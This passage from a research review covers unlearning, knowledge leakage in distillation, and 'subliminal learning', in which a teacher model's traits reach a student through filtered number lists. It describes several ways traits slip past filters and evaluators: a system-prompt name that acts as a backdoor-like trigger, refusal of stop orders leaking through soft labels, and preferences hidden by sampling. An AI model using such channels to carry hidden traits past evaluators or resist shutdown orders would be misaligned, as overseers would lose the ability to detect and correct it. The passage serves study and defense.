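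Roger also proposed applying an unlearning objective during pretraining, so that the model would be trained to predict harmful text badly instead of merely skipping it. Another commenter recalled that researchers had found this to harm a model's general abilities, but didn't have a reference. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since tried a version in *DETER*, with medical knowledge as the unwanted ability. They removed the most strongly medical documents, up to 20% of the corpus, and after every 50 ordinary training steps took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents.

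They then counted how many tokens of biomedical text each model needed to match the loss of a model trained on all the data. At about one billion parameters, the model needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. It needed about 3 times as many tokens as filtering alone at the smallest model size and about 20 times as many at the largest, with little loss of general ability.

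One extra step in fifty is close to the budget Roger had in mind, although it requires a new pretraining run. The result is less reassuring in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the large model's pretraining. When they extended the attack to 0.08%, the attacked model's loss on medical exam questions matched that of a model whose developers had only masked out medical tokens. Some of the slow relearning may also reflect learned avoidance, as the extreme losses under GradDiff suggested, and would then be weak evidence that the knowledge is missing.

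### When filtering the text is not enough

Roger's alternative was to filter the distillation text and leave the teacher unchanged. Addie Foote objected that a student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal the unwanted knowledge even on harmless text.

In Foote's example, a company has data centers in two places, Y and Z, and the developer doesn't want the student to learn about Y. The developer deletes every sentence that mentions Y but keeps a harmless one saying that the company's data center is in Z. When the teacher reaches the place name in that sentence, it gives high probability to both Y and Z, because it has learned both locations. A student trained to match those probabilities learns both too, even though its text never mentions Y, whereas training on the text alone would teach it only Z.

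The authors had seen something like this in a preliminary experiment, which they reported informally in the discussion without figures. They filtered the unwanted stories out of distillation data from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, without changing the teacher. The student still did well on the unwanted material. The same approach worked better with English and Korean.

Their explanation is that the contexts were similar in one case and very different in the other. In TinyStories, one ability they tried to remove was telling stories that involve trees. A story without a tree might still say that a bird landed on a fence, and a teacher that knows about trees will give some probability to "branch" there. Thousands of such predictions could teach a student a lot about trees. A bilingual teacher rarely has reason to expect a Korean word in an English sentence, so its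 predictions on English text reveal little Korean.

The obvious remedy is to apply unlearning to the teacher before distillation, since this changes its predictions. It did not fully work for the tree stories. The researchers mention that a student of a small teacher that had unlearned the stories was still vulnerable to relearning them, which they would not have expected after filtering and ordinary pretraining. They published no numbers, so this is only a warning about how thorough the suppression has to be.

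Better documented versions of the leak come from simpler networks. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) reports the best-known example. The teacher had learned to recognize all ten handwritten digits, and the student trained on the teacher's soft labels for every digit except 3. The student misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias for the digit 3 was too low. Raising that bias to the value that gave the best test results reduced the number of misread threes to 14. Another student trained only on 7s and 8s, and after a similar adjustment its error rate over all ten digits was 13.2%.

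The adjustment matters to anyone who checks a student only by its behavior. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's labels on other digits, but before the adjustment, one bias term hid part of that knowledge and made the student look noticeably worse at 3s than it was.

A student can extrapolate from 2s and 8s to 3s because digits share shapes. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, removed that possibility by training the teacher on random labels, which it could only memorize. In one small example with three classes, a student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 60% of the points got about 50% of the remaining points right, while a student trained on the class labels alone got about 30%, roughly chance. They argue that enough soft labels determine the teacher's whole function, so the student also matches the teacher on inputs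 it has never seen.

The result depends strongly on temperature. The teacher divides its raw scores by this number before turning them into probabilities, so a high temperature gives unlikely answers more probability. In a small transformer that had memorized sums in modular arithmetic, Behrens and Zdeborová found that at a temperature of 10 students could recover every sum that the experimenters had held back. At 0.1 the soft labels were almost hard labels, and the student's performance no longer depended on the teacher. Higher temperatures also made students learn faster. So if developers follow one author's guess and raise the temperature to reduce the compute UNDO needs, they may also pass on more of the knowledge that remains in an imperfectly suppressed teacher.

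These networks were tiny, and no distillation run could make a student match a large language model on every possible input. Filtering also works for some kinds of content. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that the student memorized substantially less when the training examples most at risk of memorization were removed before distillation. It also found slightly more memorization with hard labels than with soft ones, the reverse of what the leak would suggest. Verbatim memorization probably differs because a particular passage seldom affects the teacher's predictions on other text.

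Resistance to a stop order seems closer to the tree case than to the Korean one, because complying and refusing are two replies to the same order. A developer who deletes every refusal from the distillation text still keeps the orders. Teacher B in the earlier example answered "Stopping" 90% of the time and gave "Refusing" a probability of 0.09, and a soft-label student would copy that 0.09 even from transcripts in which the agent always stops. One of the authors raised much the same concern about distilling models to reason honestly, asking how much probability a model gives to dishonest continuations while it writes honest ones.

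A developer could train the student only on text the teacher wrote, so that it never sees these probabilities. That reduces the leak but may not stop it. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, teachers that had trained on a benchmark's questions passed some of that knowledge to students through text on other subjects.

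## Traits passed through number sequences, and the rival explanations

Text on one subject can pass on a teacher model's knowledge of another. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested an extreme case, using text with almost no subject. They had a language model with a preference for a particular animal write lists of numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those lists. The second copy developed the same preference. They named the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026.

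### The experiment

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the following procedure under many settings. The teacher receives a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You love cats. You think about cats all the time." It then continues thousands of short sequences like "378, 232, 489, 550", and a filter discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student, another copy of the original model without the cat prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies by hard-label distillation. The researchers then ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each, and count the replies that contain "cat".

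According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through the company's fine-tuning service. In Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. They trained Qwen with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a small update to them. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that traits also pass through computer code and written-out reasoning.

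Later groups ran the cat experiment on the same Qwen model and got different results. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), Li, Ying and colleagues report that the student named the cat in 91.1% of its answers, against 3.1% for the untrained model. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt, named it in 2.9% of answers, so training on numbers alone does not produce the preference. Blank and colleagues got an average of 67.7% over six runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 49.0% to 86.4%, and Nief and colleagues got 39.0% at best. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation between their runs came from the random seed for generating the teacher's lists, and little from the seed for training the student.

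The student learns more than a tendency to say one word. Blank and colleagues write that a student with a cat preference never answers "cat" when asked for its *least* favorite animal. Their students also picked up styles of speech from numbers. A student whose teacher loved haiku answered a request to talk about rivers with a short poem, and the student of a pirate introduced itself as a rum-swilling captain. Blank and colleagues had added a stricter filter, in which a second model looked for numbers linked to the trait. For cats, it would flag a 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in a standard computer encoding.

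A student doesn't always acquire the same trait its teacher had. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher a love of one of 30 colors, cities or animals, and measured how much the student's probability for each of the 30 rose relative to its starting value. A teacher that loved emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases (75.3%), another trait, usually a related one, gained more than the teacher's own. The pattern held when they ranked the answers by final probability instead. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss what the student did acquire.

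### The argument from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that rests on teacher and student starting from the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate its core as algebra. Let $\theta_0$ be the common starting weights, and suppose that training has moved the teacher to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. Write $z(\theta)$ for a model's outputs on the student's training prompts. The Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small $\Delta$,

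$$z(\theta_0 + \Delta) - z(\theta_0) \approx J\Delta$$

The student trains to close this gap. If its loss is half the squared gap, the gradient at the start is $-J^\top J\Delta$, and one step at learning rate $\eta$ moves the student by

$$\delta = \eta\, J^\top J \Delta$$

The inner product of two movements is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. For the student's step and the teacher's movement, it is

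$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, \Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \eta\, \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about.

We can apply this to the trait if we know how the teacher acquired it. Let $L$ be a loss that falls as a model comes to love cats, and suppose the teacher took one small step of size $\varepsilon$ down its gradient, so that $\Delta = -\varepsilon \nabla L$. The student's step then changes $L$ by about $\nabla L \cdot \delta = -(\eta/\varepsilon)\,\|J\Delta\|^2$, which is zero or negative. So the student moves toward loving cats or stays where it is, even though it has seen no examples about cats.

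An example with two weights shows this. Training raised the teacher's first weight by 0.3 and lowered its second by 0.1. The student starts from the teacher's original weights and trains on one prompt, for which the output is the sum of the two weights, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. The student's step raises both weights by $0.2\eta$, which moves the first weight toward the teacher's and the second away from it. The inner product of this step with the teacher's change is $\eta(0.3 \times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.2) = 0.04\eta$, or $\eta \times 0.2^2$, as the formula requires. Suppose a second prompt is added, for which the output is the first weight minus the second. The gap there is 0.4, and the combined step is $(0.6\eta, -0.2\eta)$, which points directly toward the teacher's weights. Together, the two prompts are enough to determine the teacher's whole change, even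 if neither concerns the trait.

The argument fails at its first line when the teacher and student start from different weights. Suppose the teacher started from $\theta_0'$, where its Jacobian was $J'$. The gap in outputs is then $z(\theta_0') - z(\theta_0) + J'\Delta$. The first two terms don't depend on the trait, and comparison with a control student removes them. The remaining step is $\eta J^\top J'\Delta$, and its inner product with $\Delta$ is $\eta\,(J\Delta)\cdot(J'\Delta)$. This is no longer a square, so it can have either sign. If the student's output in the first example were the second weight minus the first, $J\Delta$ would be −0.4 while $J'\Delta$ stayed at 0.2, and the student would move away from the teacher. Even a student that moved along $\Delta$ might not acquire the trait, because the same weight change can have a different effect in a different network.

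Li and colleagues also identify the shared Jacobian as the condition for transfer. In their small digit classifier, the student reached 75.16% accuracy when it started from the same weights as the teacher and 9.52%, about chance, when it started from different ones.

Even with a shared start, the guarantee is weak. The inner product can be zero, which happens when the teacher's outputs on the student's prompts don't reflect how the teacher's weights changed. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers on digits and clothing, then trained a teacher further to confuse trousers with sandals. A student from the same starting weights learned to match the teacher's outputs on digits only. In convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion came through. In a narrow network of the simplest kind, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher. Student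 and teacher shared starting weights in both cases, but the digit outputs carried more information about the clothing change in the narrow network.

The guarantee also covers only the first step, because later steps start from weights the student has already changed, where the Jacobian is different. Zhang and Chen found that a student first improved and then got worse as its teacher moved further from the start. Li and colleagues tracked each step in their digit classifier and found a weak, noisy but persistent push in the right direction, which accumulated over the steps.

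A more awkward gap is that the algebra does not directly cover the main experiment. A teacher that loves cats because of its system prompt has exactly the student's weights, so $\Delta$ is zero. The argument then applies only if some small change to the weights would have much the same effect as the prompt, which is plausible but not part of the proof. Blank and colleagues also tested a case that fits the algebra better, using a teacher they fine-tuned on 400 questions and answers about its favorite animal. Its student named the cat only 19.2% of the time after nine passes through the data, well below the students of prompted teachers.

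### Divergence tokens

The algebra doesn't show which numbers carry the trait. Zur and colleagues proposed early on that some tokens are entangled. A model has far more tokens than internal dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of some unrelated tokens, such as "087". A student that learns to write 087 might then come to favor owls. According to Blank and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still transferred when they trained students without the entangled tokens.

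Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that the trait passes through divergence tokens. Suppose a teacher that loves cats and another that loves owls continue the same number sequence. At most positions they would write the same digit, because the loved animal hardly affects the choice. At a few positions the cat teacher would write 7 where the owl teacher would write 4. These are the divergence tokens, and only they distinguish the two teachers. The main evidence, according to Nief and colleagues, is that the effect vanished when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the student's loss.

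Lawrence Feng's post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data* (2026) describes an experiment that fits this account. Feng trained some students for up to 40 passes over 10,000 number lists and others for two passes over 25,800 lists. The second group saw fewer examples, counting repeats (51,600 versus up to 400,000), but acquired more of the cat preference, and the difference grew with the size of the LoRA update. New lists add divergence tokens that repeated lists don't, and only the true trait is consistent with all of them. Feng adds that this doesn't explain why small updates need so much less data than large ones.

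It is less clear whether the signal lies in the sequences or in how often each number appears. Cloud and colleagues, using GPT-4.1 nano, and Schrodi and colleagues, using Qwen and Gemma, shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its replies, which kept every number but destroyed the order. Transfer fell sharply, and both groups concluded that sequence structure mattered. Tang and colleagues got a different result with Pythia-160M, a research model with 160 million parameters. They counted how often the teacher began a reply with each number, then filled new sequences with random draws at those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models of about a billion parameters, so the answer seems to depend on the model.

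With soft labels, the trait can also pass openly, through the probabilities the teacher gives to related words. Tang and colleagues had students match only the teacher's most likely next tokens, on text screened for mentions of the animal. The teacher put words related to its animal among its top ten candidates more than a hundred times as often as the untuned model did. This resembles the leak in the tree stories. Excluding 43 animal-name tokens from the loss cut transfer drastically, though some remained when teacher and student came from the same model. The remaining transfer is a better candidate for subliminal transfer, but Tang and colleagues caution that other related words may have stayed in the loss.

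### A single direction in the activations

Blank and colleagues studied what the student learns from the divergence tokens in its training data and concluded that it mostly learns one steering vector. As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a long list of numbers, called the activations, and passes it to the next layer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's behavior one way, for example toward talking about cats.

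The teacher's vector is the average difference in Qwen's activations when it runs on the same number prompts with the cat system prompt rather than a neutral one. The student's vector is the difference between its activations and the original model's, both under the neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. For control students, the alignment stayed near 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

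They then intervened on both vectors. When they removed the teacher's vector from the cat-loving teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference for cats. When they added the vector to a model with no cat prompt and had it write the numbers, students acquired the preference. Adding the student's vector to the original model made it favor cats without any training. Cancelling that direction in a trained student removed over half of its preference.

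This account would explain how meaningless data can transmit a trait. Adding a cat vector changes what a model writes about animals, but it also has arbitrary side effects on which digits the model writes. The filter leaves only the side effects. The easiest way for the student to reproduce them is to learn the vector itself, which also gives it the preference for cats. The side effects differ from model to model, which would explain why Blank and colleagues saw no transfer between unrelated models. They also found that students learned random vectors in the same way, without any recognizable change in behavior.

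The account also predicts which traits transfer, and this prediction largely held. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how strongly the teacher's vector alone could make Qwen favor the animal with how much of that preference students acquired, and found a rank correlation of 0.752. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made Qwen name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to students.

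Zhao and Zhong add support from a much larger set of pairs. They tested several ways to predict how much a teacher's trait would raise each of the 30 possible answers. Adding the teacher's vector to the student and recording the change gave correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across twelve settings. Comparing how two traits shifted the teacher's number probabilities did somewhat worse in every setting, and the two measures based on token entanglement gave correlations mostly close to zero.

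The vector probably does not explain the whole effect. Adding it to the original model made the teacher's numbers easier to predict, but only by about 32% as much as the real cat prompt did. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fully account for the effect in Qwen, and that a vector could not explain subliminal learning in small image classifiers, where a student that could learn only such fixed shifts stayed near chance. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) conflicts more directly with the vector explanation. Its students imitated a steering vector when the teacher had one, but not when the teacher had a prompt, as in the standard experiment. Adding random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 2.7 times stronger in Gemma and 1.8 times stronger in Llama, and the paper takes this as a sign that non-semantic structure in the weights plays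 a large part.

Tang and colleagues also found that the strength of the teacher's vector predicted transfer in Pythia, but they could no longer detect this relation after accounting for how strongly the teacher preferred its animal. A simple preference test on the teacher predicted transfer about as well as the vector's strength did.

### The dispute over LoRA

Most of this evidence comes from students that researchers trained with LoRA. For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, and uses

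$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. It sets how complex the update can be, and $\alpha$ scales the update. Nief and colleagues varied the rank and argued that subliminal learning is a by-product of this fine-tuning method. Transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at intermediate ranks, and fell again at higher ones. It disappeared with full fine-tuning, in which every weight can change freely. The table gives the percentage of answers that named the teacher's animal, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student model throughout.

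| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Owl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 9.5 | 8.9 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 20.8 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 50.4 | 16.1 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 21.4 |
| 128 | 1.4 | 37.1 | 13.5 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 0.9 |

The original experiments used rank 8, which is close to where transfer peaks for cats but not for wolves or owls. This may explain why so few animal preferences transferred in Qwen.

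The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default prompt begins with its name and maker, and the students were trained with it. At rank 32, the wolf student named a wolf in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. The 12.9% is probably Qwen's usual rate under an empty prompt, since it barely changed with rank. The contrast was sharper for students trained with a prompt calling the model ChatGPT. At rank 8, they named a wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's default.

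Nief and colleagues traced much of this to the word "Qwen" in the model's system prompt. Applying the LoRA update only where the model processed that word recovered most of the effect, and turning the update off only there removed most of it. The name had become a trigger, much as in the backdoor experiments. An evaluator who tested such a student under a different system prompt might see no sign of the trait.

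At ranks below 64, a single direction in the learned update recovered most of the effect, which fits the steering-vector account well. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer with full fine-tuning in three model families.

Feng's post disputes the claim about rank. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate for every rank they compared, but with the scaling they chose, low ranks need a higher one. Using their learning rate and 10,000 examples, Feng reproduced the rise and fall. When Feng tuned the rate for each rank and discarded students that had started to write gibberish, low ranks transferred the trait well, but rank 256 and full fine-tuning still did not at any learning rate. They needed more data. With 250,000 examples, the trait transferred at every LoRA rank, and full fine-tuning approached the same level of transfer as the number of examples grew toward a million.

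In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the student almost never named the cat for about a thousand steps, even though its probability for "cat" was rising smoothly. The usual sampling procedure drops unlikely tokens, so the preference seemed to appear all at once when that probability crossed the cutoff. Testing a model by reading its answers can therefore miss a preference that is already developing.

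The other reply comes from Tang and colleagues, who got transfer in Pythia-160M with full fine-tuning and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to every weight. Blank and colleagues, by contrast, found that SGD failed and that students needed an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. They argue that under SGD a few weights with very large gradients drown out the faint signal. Nief and colleagues, however, found that SGD worked about as well as an adaptive optimizer on the same Qwen model, though Blank and colleagues tried those settings and could not reproduce the result. Tang and colleagues needed a much higher learning rate for SGD than for Adam, so the failures may come from tuning, but nobody has shown that for Qwen.

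After these replies, it is settled that a preference can pass between copies of one model through filtered numbers, and that neither LoRA nor an adaptive optimizer is necessary. The inverted U in the table mostly reflects one learning rate and a small dataset. Neither reply tested Nief and colleagues' finding about system prompts, so it still stands. The mechanism is still an open question, but the divergence token and steering vector explanations don't really conflict, because the first concerns which training examples matter and the second concerns what the student learns from them. Both could be right for Qwen without being right for every network.

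Feng's result on data is the less reassuring one for distillation in practice. Full fine-tuning looked safe with 10,000 examples but not with a million, and a student with fresh weights needs far more text than a million short lists contain. However, the shared-start argument gives no reason to expect transfer to such a student.

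## Small image classifiers with re-randomized layers

The shared-start argument explains why a student moves toward a teacher that began from the same weights, but it does not show that every weight has to match. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) tested which weights have to match. They used a digit classifier small enough for a teacher and its student to train in a few minutes on ordinary processors, and ran each main experiment with 20 random seeds.

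The classifier is a multilayer perceptron, a network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Two hidden layers turn an image into 256 numbers, the hidden representation. Two output layers, the class head and the auxiliary head, are applied separately to this representation, and each of their outputs is a weighted sum of the 256 numbers plus a constant. The class head has ten outputs, one score per digit. The auxiliary head's outputs have no assigned meaning, and there are ten of them in the baseline.

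The teacher learns from 60,000 labeled digits through its class head alone. Its auxiliary head keeps its random starting weights, but the auxiliary outputs still change because the hidden layers beneath them change. The student then trains on 300,000 images of random noise to reproduce the teacher's auxiliary outputs. After that, it classifies real digits, which it has never seen, through its untrained class head. Guessing would give 10% accuracy. Cloud and colleagues designed this experiment as a small companion to their work on language models.

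### Redrawing one part at a time

When the student and teacher shared all their starting weights, the student's accuracy rose with the number of auxiliary outputs and approached the teacher's. Brockers and colleagues then re-randomized the starting weights of one part of the student at a time.

Re-randomizing the first hidden layer weakened the transfer, but with enough auxiliary outputs the student still learned to classify digits. The same happened when the second hidden layer or both hidden layers were re-randomized. In the most favorable version, both layers were re-randomized and the student learned to copy 500 auxiliary outputs on five million noise images. Brockers and colleagues also froze the teacher's class head and the student's auxiliary head. The student reached 96.82% accuracy, compared with 96.86% for the teacher.

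The output heads mattered far more. A new auxiliary head strongly suppressed the transfer even though both hidden layers still matched. With a new class head, the average student performed at chance no matter how many auxiliary outputs it copied.

The class-head result follows from a short proof. A random class head is equally likely to assign its ten sets of weights to the digits in any order, so averaged over all orders it labels each image correctly one time in ten. An individual student can do better by luck. If its hidden layers separate the digits perfectly, a random class head in effect assigns the ten labels to the ten groups at random, and accuracy is about 20% if two of the labels happen to be correct.

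Chance accuracy is therefore poor evidence that nothing passed from the teacher. The student may have learned to separate the digits well but matched them to the wrong labels, much as one bias term hid the earlier student's knowledge of the digit 3. A relearning test on the class head, using a few labeled digits, could distinguish this from a student that learned nothing from the teacher.

### Why matching heads let the signal through

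To illustrate the mechanism, suppose the hidden representation has only two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$. The class head predicts "4" when $h_2$ is larger and "9" when $h_1$ is larger, and the two auxiliary outputs are $h_1 + 2h_2$ and $h_1$. If the teacher's auxiliary outputs for an image are 7 and 1, then $h_1$ must be 1 and $h_2$ must be 3, so the teacher predicts "4".

A student with the same auxiliary head can output 7 and 1 only if its hidden numbers are also 1 and 3. Its class head matches the teacher's, so it also predicts "4", regardless of which hidden weights produced those numbers.

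Now give the student a different auxiliary head, with outputs $2h_1 + h_2$ and $h_2$. To output 7 and 1 it needs hidden numbers 3 and 1, and its class head answers "9". This student copies the teacher's outputs perfectly and gets the digit wrong. In general, if $\Omega$ is the matrix of auxiliary weights and $R$ is any invertible matrix,

$$\Omega h = (\Omega R^{-1})(R h)$$

The training loss depends only on this product, so it cannot favor the teacher's representation $h$ over a scrambled version $Rh$. The class head works on $h$ but not on $Rh$.

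Shared hidden layers can partly make up for a mismatch between the student's and teacher's auxiliary heads, because the student's head also trains. The student's hidden activations for a noise image start out close to the teacher's, so the auxiliary weights that best reproduce the teacher's outputs are close to the teacher's own, and training pulls the student's head toward them. If the hidden layers are also random, the student's activations are unrelated to the teacher's, and training doesn't pull the head toward the teacher's weights. The theory therefore predicts failure when both are random, as they are in a student that starts with entirely fresh weights.

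Li and colleagues concluded from their digit experiment that the student and teacher must share an initialization. But the student that failed was initialized differently from the teacher in every layer, including the class head. A mismatched class head alone would have caused this failure, so the experiment does not show that the hidden layers must match.

### How much gets through

When the hidden layers are new, each auxiliary output fixes the student's representation along only one direction. Suppose the teacher separates a digit from the others by shifting its representation a distance $\mu$ along the direction that the class head reads for that digit. With $m$ auxiliary outputs and a representation of $d$ numbers, the part of the shift that reaches the student is roughly

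$$\mu \cdot \frac{m}{d}$$

With 10 outputs and 256 hidden numbers, about 4% of the shift survives, and the student has to find it among noise. Five hundred outputs are enough to determine all 256 hidden numbers, which would explain why that student matched its teacher.

Shared hidden layers make the channel much more efficient. In the baseline set-up, a student that copied a single auxiliary output reached about 83% accuracy when it saw enough noise images, but more noise images than that lowered its accuracy. With only 1,000 noise images per pass through the data, adding auxiliary outputs raised accuracy to at most about 29%.

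A slightly wrong auxiliary head does lasting damage. Brockers and colleagues added random noise to the student's auxiliary weights and derived a limit on how well its first updates can line up with the teacher's changes. If $r$ is the size of the noise relative to the weights, the alignment falls to at most $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ of its former value, or about 89% when the noise is half as large as the weights. The number of auxiliary outputs does not appear in the formula, so adding outputs with the same kind of error doesn't remove the distortion.

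The student does not need the teacher's architecture either. Transfer still worked when the student had one hidden layer fewer or one more, and when it was convolutional with about as many weights (some 337,600) as a perceptron teacher. Only the student's two heads matched the teacher's. The convolutional student trained on smooth, cloudlike noise because independent random pixels hardly activate such a network. Students with a very narrow first layer could not reproduce the teacher's outputs, and very wide ones fitted the particular noise images without learning the underlying pattern. Transfer also weakened as the task grew from ten classes to larger sets of handwritten characters, though the teacher stayed accurate.

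### Where the student changes

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, studied a similar classifier with three auxiliary outputs and 512 units in each hidden layer. In their network a single output layer holds both the digit scores and the auxiliary outputs. They froze or redrew parts of the student, and Li and colleagues ran related tests:

| Study | Change to the student | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
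| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | Train only the hidden layers | 75.2% | 73.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Train only the auxiliary head | 75.2% | 8.4% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Freeze the layer that reads the image | 42.3% | 15.2% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Freeze the output layer | 42.3% | 38.2% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Redraw the whole output layer | 64.3% | 9.3% |
| Chauhan and Shah | Redraw only its auxiliary part | 64.3% | 38.0% |

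The hidden layers do the learning, and the output layer mainly has to stay unchanged. The two baselines for Chauhan and Shah come from different sets of five random seeds, so small gaps between rows mean little. Chauhan and Shah's student with a new auxiliary part did better than the strong suppression in Brockers and colleagues' experiment would suggest, possibly because it copied only three outputs. Brockers and colleagues found that accuracy with a new auxiliary head at first fell as they added outputs, and their theory does not explain this initial drop.

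Chauhan and Shah argue that the limit on transfer is geometric and has little to do with how much information the auxiliary outputs carry. When they raised the teacher's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the teacher still classified 94.8% of digits correctly, but the student's accuracy fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. They estimate that the auxiliary outputs still held 1.79 bits of information about the digit, compared with 1.84 at a lower learning rate where transfer worked. They attribute the collapse to the teacher moving too far from the shared starting point. Brockers and colleagues' results suggest, more specifically, that the teacher's class head may have moved away from the copy the student was still using.

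Averaging the auxiliary outputs of several teachers also weakened transfer. The student reached 64.3% with one teacher, 34.8% with a second teacher from its own random start, and 19.8% with five teachers. Chauhan and Shah propose averaging as a safeguard but did not test whether the student would keep the skills a developer wants.

They also propose a warning signal based on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks represent the same images, with a maximum of 1. As they moved the teacher's initialization away from the student's in 16 steps, CKA and student accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. Transfer had halved at a CKA of about 0.85. In the learning-rate experiment, however, transfer had already collapsed at a CKA of 0.89, so no single threshold works for both experiments.

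In transformers, the architecture behind language models, *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models* (2025) found that transfer dropped substantially between models with different initial weights, even though their overall CKA exceeded 0.9. The study traces this to a mismatch in the small part of the representation that carries the trait. CKA also ignores rotations by design, but in Brockers and colleagues' theory a rotated representation makes the class head fail.

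### Following the gradients, and a failed remedy

The shared-start guarantee covers only the student's first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked the whole training run of a digit classifier with shared starting weights and three auxiliary outputs. At each step they compared the gradient the student was following with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. The cosine similarity between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, which is almost perpendicular. This weak alignment was enough to bring students to 55.3% accuracy on average over 100 seeds, with a range from 26% to 76%.

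To test whether the push caused the learning, they removed it. If $g$ is the student's gradient and $t$ is the gradient for digit classification, they replaced $g$ with

$$g - \frac{g \cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\, t$$

whenever the two agreed. Accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong causal evidence for the toy network. As a defense it requires labeled examples of the unwanted trait, which a developer worried about an unknown trait would not have.

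Kitkana and Arora also tried liminal training, which adds a penalty for departing from the student's own original predictions. The penalty stays at full strength for the first pass through the data and then shrinks steadily to zero. The student learned more slowly at first but sped up again as the penalty shrank, and final accuracy was still 49.0%.

Liminal training did much better in language models. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After training on number lists, the students' probability of naming the teacher's favorite animal rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.2 with liminal training. On worked solutions to math problems, the rises were 3.3 and 0.9 points. Math accuracy improved almost as much with liminal training (22.2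 points) as with ordinary fine-tuning (23.0).

Yanagisawa and colleagues average the trait over checkpoints throughout training, so a method that only delayed the trait would also score well. Delay alone probably doesn't explain their result, because in the example they plot, the probabilities stay close to those of control students the whole time.

Other ways of holding a student close to its starting point can increase transfer instead. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a longer study that shares an author with the post on LoRA rank, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-256 student on 10,000 number lists. The student barely acquired the cat preference without a penalty on the size of its update, but with the penalty it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalized rank-8 student. In a related experiment with preference data, a stronger penalty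 on departing from the original model's predictions also increased transfer. It is unclear why liminal training behaves differently, and a developer could not assume that such a penalty protects against transfer.

### From two heads to one vocabulary

A language model uses one vocabulary head, with no separate auxiliary head, to produce both the numbers a student trains on and the animal names that reveal the trait. Brockers and colleagues suggest treating the weights for number tokens as the auxiliary head and those for animal names as the class head. They did not test this, and they expect the matching requirement may be stricter because the two groups of weights are not cleanly separate.

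Li and colleagues point out that a language model computes scores for tens of thousands of tokens from only a few thousand hidden numbers, which puts it closer to the 500-output case than to the 10-output one. To limit the signal, they trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B to match their teacher on only some of the 3,584 numbers in its last layer. Students that matched 500 of these numbers named the cat in about 88% of answers, and those that matched two to five still did so in 50% to 63%. These students shared all their teacher's starting weights, so the result is weak evidence about students that don't.

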